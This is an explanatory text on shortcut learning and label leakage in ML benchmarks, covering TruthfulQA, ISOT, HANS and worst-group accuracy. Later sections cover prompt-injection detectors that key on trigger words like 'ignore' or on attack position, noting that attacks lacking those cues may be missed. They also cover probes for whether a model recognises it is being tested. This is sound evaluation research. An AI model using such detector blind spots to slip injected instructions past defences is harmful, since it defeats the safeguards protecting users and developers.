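TruthfulQA is a widely used test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Its current two-choice version has 790 questions, each with a true answer and a false one. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tried to tell the answers apart without the questions. They described each answer by six numbers:

- whether it opens with a negation
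- how many negation words it contains
- how often it hedges, with words such as "probably"
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its words are

A logistic regression on these numbers reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715. Most of the signal came from negation. The word "no" appeared in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appeared in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592.

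Namjoo and colleagues ran the same audit on 13 other datasets. HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with invented ones, had the worst AUC, 0.973. The invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a model could do very well by choosing the shorter answer. HaluBench, a later benchmark, has the same leak because 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples were copied from HaluEval QA. At the other end of the range, PIQA, a test of physical common sense, had an AUC of 0.509.

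The audit also shows why AUC measures leakage better than accuracy does. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, the six features gave 75% accuracy, but three quarters of the options are wrong, so labeling every option wrong would give the same accuracy. The AUC was only 0.542, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Why related examples must share a fold

Namjoo and colleagues measured these figures by cross-validation on five parts of the data, called folds. They kept both answers to each question in the same fold, because separating two similar answers can push the classifier toward the wrong label, as splitting a minimal pair does. The AUC is then too low, and a dataset that still contains cues may pass the check.

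Related examples that tend to have the same answer inflate the score when they are split between training and test folds. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) audited VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor scenes, with a random forest that never saw the videos. It scored 43.0 when they assigned questions to folds at random and 38.8 when they kept all questions about a scene in the same fold. The difference came from regularities within individual scenes. The researchers recommend reporting both scores.

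An estimate of what chance alone would produce also has to take the pairs into account. Namjoo and colleagues swapped the labels "true" and "false" within randomly chosen pairs, so that each question still had one true and one false answer, and repeated the audit 10,000 times. The AUC averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, and no repetition reached 0.715.

### Pruning the pairs that leak

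To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues developed a procedure called Audit-Prune, which deletes the pairs that contribute most to the leak. For pair $i$ and feature $f$, let $g_{i,f}$ be the true answer's value minus the false answer's, measured in standard deviations. Let $\bar g_f$ be the average gap across all pairs and $\beta_f$ the weight that the logistic regression gives the feature. The pair's score is

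$$b_i = \sum_{f:\ g_{i,f}\,\bar g_f > 0} |\beta_f|\,|g_{i,f}|$$

The sum includes only features on which the pair follows the general trend. Suppose true answers tend to contain more negation and to be longer, with weights of 0.8 and 0.1. If a pair's true answer has 2 standard deviations more negation than its false answer but is 1 standard deviation shorter, the pair scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Length adds nothing, because in this pair it runs against the trend. The procedure is then:

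1. Fit the logistic regression to all pairs and score each pair.
2. Delete the pair with the highest score.
3. Refit the regression, recalculate the scores and measure the AUC again with grouped folds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53.
5. Go through the deleted pairs and restore each one that leaves the AUC within the limit. Stop when a full pass restores none.

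The deletions reduced the dataset from 790 pairs to 387, and the last step restored 89. On the resulting 476 pairs, the AUC was 0.528 and the accuracy was 52.2%. Refitting after each deletion was essential. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and deleted them in order of score, the AUC never fell below 0.583, presumably because the remaining pairs contained cues that the original scores did not reflect.

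The AUC of 0.528 (95% confidence interval 0.503 to 0.557) is somewhat optimistic because the procedure chose these pairs for their low AUC, and Namjoo and colleagues mark it as a post-selection estimate. They also report that AFLite, the filter described earlier, left an AUC of 0.603 when it cut the dataset to the same size. Audit-Prune has an advantage in this comparison because it deletes pairs based on the same features that the test measures.

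Better evidence comes from Namjoo and colleagues, who trained classifiers to recognise true answers from the internal activations of nine language models. They tested the classifiers on 131 new questions for which a language model wrote answers with the cues reversed, so that the false answer was longer and contained the negation and hedging. On these questions, the classifier for Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% after training on all of TruthfulQA, 24.2% after training on random sets of 476 pairs and 45.0% after training on the cleaned set. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly on the reversed questions when trained on the cleaned set, and none changed significantly on 131 questions with naturally written answers. Cleaning therefore weakened the shortcut, but the Llama classifier probably still used it to some extent, because 45.0% is below chance.

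Pruning also changed what the benchmark covers. It kept 6 of the 22 questions about superstitions and 1 of the 10 about politics, but all 9 in the "subjective" category. The ranking of 14 language models stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.915 between the pruned and full benchmarks. Of 50 random subsets of the same size, 4 had a lower correlation with the full benchmark.

### A corpus that deletion cannot repair

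Classifiers routinely reach about 99% accuracy on ISOT, a popular corpus of real and fake news. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, reached 99.1% with a simple linear model and then looked for what made that score possible. The corpus combines 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged.

A classifier given only the "subject" field scored 100%, because the two classes share no subject labels. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Duplicates were so common that 19.4% of the articles in an ordinary test set also appeared word for word in the training set.

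Fixing these faults hardly changed the result. Verma measured F1, which combines the share of fake articles that a classifier finds with the share of articles it labels fake that are actually fake. For a logistic regression on the text alone, F1 fell from 0.994 to 0.981 after Verma removed the agency's name and the duplicates. It was still 0.926 after he deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights. The classifier scored 0.933 when trained on only 543 articles. The remaining signal was house style, such as weekday datelines in the real articles and image credits in the fake ones, which was spread over too many words to delete. The models had learned to recognise the publisher, much as a classifier can learn which dataset an image came from.

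Other tests support this explanation. When Verma trained on some subjects and tested on others, the linear model's F1 was 0.94 after he adjusted for the smaller share of fake articles. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, scored 0.9995 on held-back articles about the training subjects but only 0.69 on the other subjects. He also trained models on the whole corpus and tested them on 1,267 fact-checked political statements from the LIAR dataset. Their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and all were less accurate than labelling every statement true. The statements averaged 18 words and the articles 415, so the change in length may explain some of that failure.

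Audit-Prune would help little here because almost every article shows where it came from. A designer would need true and false articles from the same publishers. Verma suggests using articles that an outlet later retracted or corrected.

### What a failed baseline leaves open

A partial-input baseline that scores at chance rules out only the cues that this classifier could find in the part of the input it saw. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this by adding a code letter to each sentence of a pair in SNLI, so that the two letters together reveal the label. If the first sentence has A, then B in the second means that the second sentence follows from the first, F means that it contradicts the first, and D means that it does neither. With other first letters, B, F and D are matched to the labels differently, so every letter occurs equally often with every label. A classifier that sees either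 sentence alone can only guess, but one that sees both letters can score 100%.

They also found a natural leak of this kind. A classifier that read only the second sentence scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the caption raised this to 74.6%. The gain equals 15% of the examples the first classifier got wrong. For instance, the noun "camera" helped the second classifier label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, because children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it. The noun gives almost no information about whether the boy is crying, so a person would not count this as inference.

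The type of classifier matters even when it is given the right features. In the made-up set of 400 e-mails where urgency and the sender's location together determine the label, a logistic regression given both cues would score at chance, because it only adds up separate evidence from each. A decision tree would score 100%, because it can split on location after splitting on urgency. Audit-Prune uses a logistic regression, so its 476 pairs could still contain combinations of the six features that predict the label.

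Testing with a stronger model can also reveal cues that a weaker one missed. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, audited 11,990 multiple-choice items from an exam for Ukrainian judges. He hid the question text and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 each item's four options in eight random orders. If it chose the right option at least five times, he deleted the item. On the 8,128 items that remained, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question text, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% under the same condition.

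Ovcharov also found that a model can beat chance just by favoring one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was right for 29% of the questions. He therefore subtracted a baseline from each model's score, equal to what its position preferences alone would produce. GPT-5.6 still scored 26.5 points above its baseline, while Llama scored 0.5 points above its own.

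### What a successful baseline leaves open

GPT-5.6 may have used legal knowledge to recognise the options that read like real law. That would still be a fault in a test of whether a model can answer the question, but a different one from a habit of the exam's writers. Poliak and colleagues similarly distinguish using background knowledge of the world, which arguably shows some understanding of language, from using statistical irregularities in a dataset, which does not.

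Brown and colleagues separate cues in a dataset from a model's prior knowledge by testing a language model before and after training it on the dataset's own text. On VSI-Bench, without the videos, the model scored 24.7 before training and 42.7 on held-out questions afterwards. It had learned regularities such as "2" being the answer to more than half of the counting questions. On MMMU, which requires a lot of factual knowledge, training changed the score only from 34.2 to 33.6, although it raised plain accuracy by 5.4 points. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, so most of that success probably came from what it already knew.

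Negation in TruthfulQA is harder to classify. The questions are about misconceptions, so the true answer is often a denial, and deleting "not" from it makes it false. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that a general test of truthfulness should not reveal so much through the form of its answers. One of their rewritten answers corrects the belief that cracking knuckles causes arthritis by stating, without a negation, that it "creates harmless gas bubbles in joint fluid". A designer can rewrite answers this way until negation is equally common in true and false answers, which would keep the questions about superstitions that pruning mostly deleted.

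A dataset can contain a leak that a particular model does not use. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied a benchmark in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's work and identifies the step that went wrong. In 310 of 311 logs from one agent, the recorded reasoning stopped at the faulty step because of how the benchmark's makers had inserted the error. GPT-4.1 scored only 58.8% despite this cue, and lost just 4.2 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7% and lost between 31 and 99 points after the same change, so the leak accounted for much of their scores.

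### Which audits to run and how much leakage to accept

Some leaks are so plain that finding them takes no classifier. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) describes a program that searches the first 1,500 characters of a court document for the names of the possible labels and predicts the one it finds. On one task this was right 96% of the time, when the most common label accounted for 50%. It makes sense to start with such searches and move on to more expensive audits:

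| Audit | What to look for in phishing data | A leak that such an audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | Label names in headers, duplicate e-mails | 19.4% of test articles also in the training set |
| Fields without the text | Date, folder, mail system | 100% accuracy from a subject label |
| Surface features | Length, urgency, negation, layout | AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA |
| Words, with the deciding part hidden | Stock phrases of one class | 67% accuracy on SNLI |
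| Language model, with the deciding part hidden, before and after training | Subtler habits of the writers | Rise from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench |

After every round of deletion or rewriting, the designer should repeat the audits, preferably with some features and classifiers that were not used in the cleaning. Brown and colleagues also compare each pruned dataset with one from which they deleted the same number of questions at random, since having fewer questions may by itself change the score.

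To set a tolerance, a designer first needs to know how far the AUC can stray from 0.5 by chance. For a score unrelated to the label, with $n_1$ examples in one class and $n_2$ in the other, its standard deviation is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}$$

If a classifier guessed at random on the 69 phishing and 77 legitimate e-mails in NEST-Phish, its AUC would have a standard deviation of 0.048, so an AUC as high as 0.58 would not be surprising. It takes about 500 examples per class for an AUC of 0.53 to differ from chance at the usual 5% level. These figures are rough. Shuffling the labels (within pairs, if there are any) gives a more accurate range for a particular audit.

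A dataset should pass only if the whole confidence interval for its AUC lies below a limit chosen in advance, set at the largest acceptable AUC. With a limit of 0.55, the cleaned TruthfulQA would narrowly fail. Testing only whether the AUC is statistically distinguishable from 0.5 is less reliable, because a small dataset can pass with a serious leak and a very large one would fail over a leak too small to matter. Among the datasets that Namjoo and colleagues audited, one with 277 examples had an AUC of exactly 0.500, but its confidence interval reached 0.571.

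The limit on AUC should depend on the size of the differences that the dataset has to measure. For a yes-or-no cue and classes of equal size, the AUC equals the accuracy of the best rule that uses only the cue, so an AUC of 0.53 means that this rule is three points more accurate than guessing. Three points hardly matter when comparing a filter that scores 60% with one that scores 90%, but they could account for the difference between 88% and 90%. A limit on the overall AUC also misses rare cues. The actors' names in the film-review experiment were too rare to change the overall AUC much, but they sharply lowered accuracy on conflicting reviews. Designers should also count how often each word occurs with each label, using the test that Gardner and colleagues propose, and examine rare words that fall just short of its threshold.

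## What does accuracy by category reveal that the average hides?

Developers can use a balanced dataset to find out which rule a model follows, by calculating its accuracy in each cell separately. In the made-up set of 400 e-mails, with 100 in each cell, three phishing filters might score as follows (in %):

| What the filter uses | Urgent phishing (aligned) | Urgent legitimate (conflicting) | Calm phishing (conflicting) | Calm legitimate (aligned) | Average |
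|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 96 | 94 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Urgency alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Both | 95 | 65 | 62 | 94 | 79 |

The filter in the last row does almost as well as the filter with the intended rule when urgency points to the right answer, but it misjudges more than a third of the other e-mails. A developer who saw only its 79% average might conclude that it is moderately good at everything.

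The averages differ this much only because half of the e-mails are conflicting. If 90% of the test e-mails were aligned, urgency alone would score 90%, the filter that uses both about 91%, and the intended rule about 95%. The gap between urgency alone and the intended rule would shrink from 45 points to 5.

The cells also show how strongly urgency affects the verdicts. The filter that uses both cues flags 95% of urgent phishing e-mails and 62% of calm ones, a difference of 33 points. It also wrongly flags 35% of urgent legitimate e-mails and 6% of calm ones, a difference of 29 points. On average, urgency therefore raises the share of e-mails flagged by 31 points. This average always equals the gap between average accuracy in the aligned cells (here 94.5%) and in the conflicting cells (63.5%). The calculation assumes that urgent and calm e-mails are otherwise alike, as they are in the Hartwell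 sets. If the urgent legitimate e-mails were also longer or more technical, those differences could explain some of the gap.

The same breakdown works for other cues, such as format in the study of evaluation-awareness probes described earlier. If accuracy is equal in all four cells, the model does not depend on the cue being tested, though it may depend on an unlisted cue spread evenly over the cells.

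### Near 0% and near 50%

Accuracy near 0% in both conflicting cells is strong evidence of a shortcut. A filter that had learned nothing would get about half of those e-mails right by guessing, so a filter that gets nearly all of them wrong must be following a consistent rule.

Accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret. If the filter also scores 50% on aligned e-mails, it is probably guessing. If it scores close to 100% on aligned e-mails, it probably follows the intended rule on some e-mails and urgency on others. More generally, suppose a filter follows urgency on a share $s$ of the e-mails:

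| On the remaining e-mails, the filter | Accuracy on aligned e-mails | Accuracy on conflicting e-mails |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the intended rule correctly | 100% | $1-s$ |
| Guesses | $(1+s)/2$ | $(1-s)/2$ |

An accuracy of 25% on conflicting e-mails could therefore come from a filter that follows urgency three quarters of the time and otherwise classifies correctly, or from one that follows urgency half the time and otherwise guesses at random. Accuracy on aligned e-mails distinguishes the two, because the first filter would score 100% and the second 75%.

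Developers should also keep the two conflicting cells separate. A filter that labels every e-mail as phishing gets all the calm phishing e-mails right and all the urgent legitimate ones wrong, so it averages 50% on conflicting e-mails even though it neither guesses at random nor uses urgency.

### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy summarises the table by its lowest cell. If $\hat Y$ is the model's answer, it is

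$$\min_{y,c}\; P(\hat Y = y \mid Y = y,\ C = c)$$

It is 62% for the filter that uses both features and 0% for the one that uses urgency alone.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compared this measure with average accuracy on three datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Cue | Smallest training cell | Average | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
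| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 56 of 4,795 images | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 images | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation | 1,521 of 206,175 pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same models were at least 99.9% accurate in every cell of their training data, so developers have to measure accuracy in each cell on held-out examples.

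Two models with similar average accuracy can differ greatly in their accuracy on the worst cell. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early on Waterbirds, a model trained in the ordinary way averaged 93.8% but reached only 6.7% in its worst cell. A model trained to minimise the loss in the worst cell averaged 93.2% and reached 86.0% in its worst cell. Choosing by average accuracy would select the first model, which misclassifies more than 90% of the images in one cell.

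If the proportions of the cells change but the examples within each cell stay similar, average accuracy can't fall below worst-group accuracy. The filter that uses both features would therefore be right at least 62% of the time in any inbox made up of these four kinds of e-mail. This guarantee fails if the examples within a cell change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the smallest group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most methods dropped noticeably. Likewise, a filter's accuracy on urgent payroll notices may be a poor guide to its accuracy on urgent security alerts.

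### Pair accuracy

Pair accuracy is the share of minimal pairs in which a model labels both examples correctly. In the Hartwell e-mails, the urgency rule gives the same label to both payment requests in each pair, so it always gets one right and one wrong. Its ordinary accuracy is 50% and its pair accuracy is 0%. The same is true of any rule that uses only the text the two e-mails share. Guessing randomly and independently on each e-mail would get both right 25% of the time.

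If the 400 e-mails consisted of such pairs, the filter that uses both features would have a pair accuracy between 58% and 64%, depending on how its mistakes fell across the pairs. That is well below its average of 79%, because a pair counts as wrong when either verdict is wrong.

Pair accuracy does not show which cue caused the mistakes. To test one cue, a developer can compare two examples that have the same label and differ only in that cue, and count how often the verdict changes. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) did this with guard models, which screen prompts and replies for harmful content. They paired each of 250 harmless replies with a harmless prompt and, separately, with a harmful one, and asked the models to judge only the reply. With the harmful prompt, the share of replies judged unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and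 6 for LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model. Because the replies were identical, the increase must come from the prompts.

### How many examples a cell needs

If a filter gets a share $p$ of $n$ e-mails right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy extends about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

on either side. For 65% of 100 e-mails, this is about 9 points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 56% to 74%. The 65% and 62% in the two conflicting cells are therefore statistically indistinguishable. It would take about 2,000 e-mails per cell to show that a difference of 3 points was more than chance. The 31-point gap between aligned and conflicting e-mails is much clearer, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

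A category with very few examples can reveal only extreme behaviour. If a filter got all 8 of NEST-Phish's urgent legitimate e-mails right, its true accuracy on such e-mails could be as low as 63%. If it got all 8 wrong, its true accuracy would probably be below 37%, which is enough to rule out guessing.

Results for the worst cell also vary more than averages do. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports these accuracies for ordinary training:

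| | Cells weighted as in training | Cells weighted equally | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.08 ± 0.20 | 88.09 ± 0.90 | 70.65 ± 3.32 |
| CelebA | 95.33 ± 0.12 | 81.18 ± 1.60 | 44.89 ± 5.30 |

Picking the lowest of several noisy figures also biases the result downward. Suppose a filter's true accuracy is 80% in every cell and each cell holds 100 e-mails. On average, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 76% with 4 cells, 73% with 16 and 70% with 64. With only 400 e-mails spread over 64 cells, each cell would hold about six, and about two times in three at least one cell would score 33% or less by chance alone.

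Developers can avoid this bias by deciding in advance which cells they expect to be weak, or by finding the worst cell with one half of the test data and measuring it again with the other half. The opposite bias arises when they try many training settings and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy, because luck probably raised its score. They then need fresh data to measure the final accuracy.

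### HANS

An influential early use of this kind of breakdown was in natural language inference. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI judged whether one sentence follows from another by comparing their words. They built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three versions of this shortcut. BERT, then a leading model, was 84% accurate on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS it scored as follows:

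| The shortcut accepts the second sentence if it is | A conflicting example | BERT, aligned | BERT, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up of words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor." → "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced." → "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| A complete phrase or clause of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." → "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

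The six figures average 55%, which on its own would look like guessing. The three older models that McCoy and colleagues tested scored no higher than 11% on any of the conflicting categories. They had few counterexamples to learn from in MultiNLI. Among its training examples in which the first sentence contained every word of the second, 2,158 supported the shortcut and 261 contradicted it.

People made a different pattern of mistakes. Crowd workers averaged only 76% on HANS, but they were about equally accurate on aligned examples (75%) and conflicting ones (77%). A shortcut based on shared words would have made them less accurate on the conflicting examples.

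Each of BERT's figures comes from 5,000 sentence pairs, so the formula above gives a margin of error of at most about 1 point. But McCoy and colleagues generated those pairs from only five templates, and accuracy varied greatly between templates. In the first row, BERT scored 39% on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" followed by "The presidents saw the tourists". It scored 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. The 16% would therefore change with different templates, although BERT would still be far below chance on most of them.

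*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) repeated the test with newly trained models. BERT averaged 52.4% on HANS and RoBERTa averaged 74.5%, so the shortcut was weaker in RoBERTa even though both models were trained on the same dataset.

### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

A prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. Attackers often tell the model to "ignore" earlier instructions, so a detector may learn to treat that word as a sign of an attack. It would then also reject a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code.

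Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a dataset called NotInject to test for this. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts, and had a language model and three people with security expertise remove irrelevant ones. A language model then wrote 339 harmless prompts, of which 113 contain one trigger word, 113 contain two and 113 contain three. The researchers compared accuracy on these prompts with accuracy on attacks and on ordinary harmless prompts:

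| Detector | Attacks | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts with trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 53.2% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 28.3% | 95.2% | 99.7% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% |

PromptGuard catches 97.1% of attacks, but it also rejects nearly three quarters of ordinary harmless prompts. Its 0.9% accuracy on NotInject therefore reflects a general tendency to flag prompts as well as any effect of trigger words. ProtectAIv2 gives clearer evidence of a shortcut, because it handles most ordinary prompts correctly but does 30 points worse when trigger words are present. Li and Liu describe its 56.6% on NotInject as close to random guessing, but that comparison means little because every prompt in the dataset is harmless. A detector that never flagged anything would score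 100%, and LlamaGuard3 comes close to doing that. InjecGuard, which Li and Liu trained, has the most even accuracy across categories of the five detectors.

In 2026 Lek and colleagues ran NotInject on several guard models. These models look for harmful content in general, so they have less reason to react to words like "ignore". The false positives, out of 113 prompts in each column, were:

| Guard model | 1 trigger word | 2 trigger words | 3 trigger words |
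|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 (1.8%) | 6 (5.3%) | 12 (10.6%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 (0.9%) | 4 (3.5%) |
| WildGuard | 1 (0.9%) | 1 (0.9%) | 3 (2.7%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 (2.7%) |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granite Guardian's increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Lek and colleagues also describe Qwen3Guard and WildGuard as more defensive when there are more trigger words, but the numbers are too small to establish this. If Qwen3Guard's true rate were the same for one and three trigger words, a split as uneven as 0 and 4 would occur about 12% of the time. Even LLaDA-Guard's zero out of 113 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

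### Changing one thing at a time

NotInject prompts may differ from ordinary prompts in more than their trigger words. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, addressed this by removing the trigger words from 113 NotInject prompts and testing the detectors again. The shares of harmless prompts they rejected were:

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts without them |
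|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

For ProtectAIv2, the trigger words explain most of the difference between ordinary prompts and NotInject. For LakeraGuard, they explain only 11 of the 49 points, so it must have rejected the prompts because of something else about them, or about the sentences left after the trigger words were removed. This result is hard to reconcile with Li and Liu's finding that LakeraGuard rejected only 12% of NotInject. However, LakeraGuard is a commercial product and may have changed between the tests, and Li and colleagues used only the prompts with three trigger words.

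They also tested whether position acts as a cue. Developers can fine-tune a language model to resist prompt injections, but in many of the datasets they use, the attack comes late in the prompt. Li and colleagues joined two harmless exam questions in one prompt and measured how often the model refused each one. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the results were:

| Model | Refused first question | Refused second question |
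|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with the StruQ defence | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with the SecAlign defence | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with the SecAlign defence | 1.1% | 89.6% |

With StruQ, Llama 3 refused 48% of the questions on average, but it refused 6% in one position and 90% in the other. This difference is strong evidence of a positional shortcut, because the questions in both positions came from the same exam and the original model answered nearly all of them.

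The evidence about unfamiliar topics is weaker. Li and colleagues report that the defences lowered average accuracy on three academic benchmarks, for example from 23.3% to 12.1% for Mistral with StruQ. They acknowledge that they did not explicitly separate familiar from unfamiliar topics. Five of their six averages also match the accuracies from the two-question test, so position could account for much of the loss.

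None of these tests covers the other conflicting cell, which would contain attacks without trigger words or attacks at the start of a prompt. A detector that relies on trigger words or position would tend to miss such attacks, which could be the more serious error for a security tool.

### Categories that nobody has named

So far, the researchers have known which cues to test. Ravuru and Srivastava developed a program, UNMASK, that searches for them automatically:

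1. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. The program repairs faulty code and removes duplicates.
3. It keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
4. It checks whether the classifier overuses that label on examples where the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
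5. A language model edits examples so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. The program measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

The last two steps matter because a classifier may ignore a cue in its training data. On MultiNLI, the program reduced 625 proposed patterns to 10. The edits confirmed that BERT used 9 of them and RoBERTa used 6. The list included word overlap and negation, which researchers already knew about. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of the answer "follows" by 11 to 15 points.

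Ravuru and Srivastava also checked the program against known categories. In CivilComments, people had marked comments that mention any of eight demographic groups. Without access to these marks, the program's patterns recovered six of the eight groups but missed "male" and "female". A simpler search for the ten words most strongly associated with toxicity found only insults and none of the groups. As a control, they ran the program on film reviews, where words such as "terrible" predict the label because they express the reviewer's opinion. As they expected, it reported no shortcuts.

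The program's negative results are less reliable than its positive ones. The pattern most strongly associated with a label in MultiNLI was "always" or a similar word in the first sentence and "never" or a similar word in the second. The program classified this pattern as unused by either model, although removing it changed the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for some confirmed patterns. The pattern occurred in only 1% of contradictions, which may have been too few for a clear result. The program also can't find a cue such as topic or writing style unless the language model can express it as a simple test. Positive results are limited too, because an edit may change more than the intended pattern. When several patterns occur together, the program removes them all, so it can overstate the effect of each one. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

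Planting a shortcut and then looking for it tests a discovery method more directly. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound. For one kind at a time, they chose training clips that also contained a second sound, such as laughter with applause. They then silenced short stretches of each clip to find the parts that most affected the classifier's answer, and asked six audio-language models to describe those parts. Another language model looked for recurring descriptions and kept those that at least three of the six models agreed on.

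Before looking at the descriptions, Bolaños and colleagues checked which shortcuts the classifiers had learned, by testing them on clips with and without the second sound. Recall, averaged over the target sound and all other sounds, changed as follows:

| Target sound | Planted cue | With the cue | Without the cue | Description found for the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
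| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The dog classifier had not learned to rely on clocks, and the method correctly did not report them as a shortcut. Of the four shortcuts that the classifiers did learn, the method clearly identified three. It labeled the fourth "continuous sound", and a person would have to listen to the bird clips to discover that the sound was wind.

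Three out of four is encouraging, but a sample this small is compatible with a true success rate between about 20% and 99%. The planted cues were also unusually strong, since every training clip of the target sound contained one. Some descriptions were misleading. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the method produced the description "explosion", apparently because the audio-language models misidentified the clapping.

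Developers should therefore test an automatically discovered category as they would any other suspected cue. If a program suggested that a phishing filter relied on exclamation marks, they could collect about 100 new legitimate e-mails with exclamation marks and 100 new phishing e-mails without them. The e-mails need to be new because those that led the program to the pattern would probably exaggerate its effect.

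## Does training on balanced data make a model use the intended rule?

Developers can use balanced data for training as well as testing, in the hope that a model will learn the intended rule if a cue doesn't help it predict the label. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Viliana Devbunova tried this with the probes described earlier, which are supposed to detect tests.

Devbunova trained one probe on two cells, benchmark questions and casual user requests, which also differ in format, and a second on all four. Both probes were logistic regressions on the activations of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They classified the following shares of prompts as tests:

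| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions (aligned) | Conversational test items (conflicting) | Casual user requests (aligned) | User requests in benchmark format (conflicting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe got nearly every conflicting prompt wrong, so it had learned the format. It almost never classified user requests as tests when they had an academic tone but no benchmark layout, so formal language was not the cause. The second probe made few mistakes in any cell, which shows that it didn't rely on format but doesn't prove that it had learned to recognise tests.

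### Purpose or source?

Every user request in Devbunova's data came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote some of these requests in benchmark format. Among the test items, the benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the conversational items came from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues. A probe could therefore separate the classes by recognising ShareGPT requests and DeepSeek-V3's rewrites. Devbunova tested the second probe on a held-out fifth of the same data, where this shortcut would also have worked.

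The conversational items make this explanation plausible. Each is only the opening turn of a MuTual dialogue, so a person reading it would have little reason to think it came from a test. But the second probe recognised at least 98.6% of these items at each of the five layers Devbunova reports. The conversational items were also shorter than the user requests, because Devbunova matched lengths only between the benchmark questions and the casual requests.

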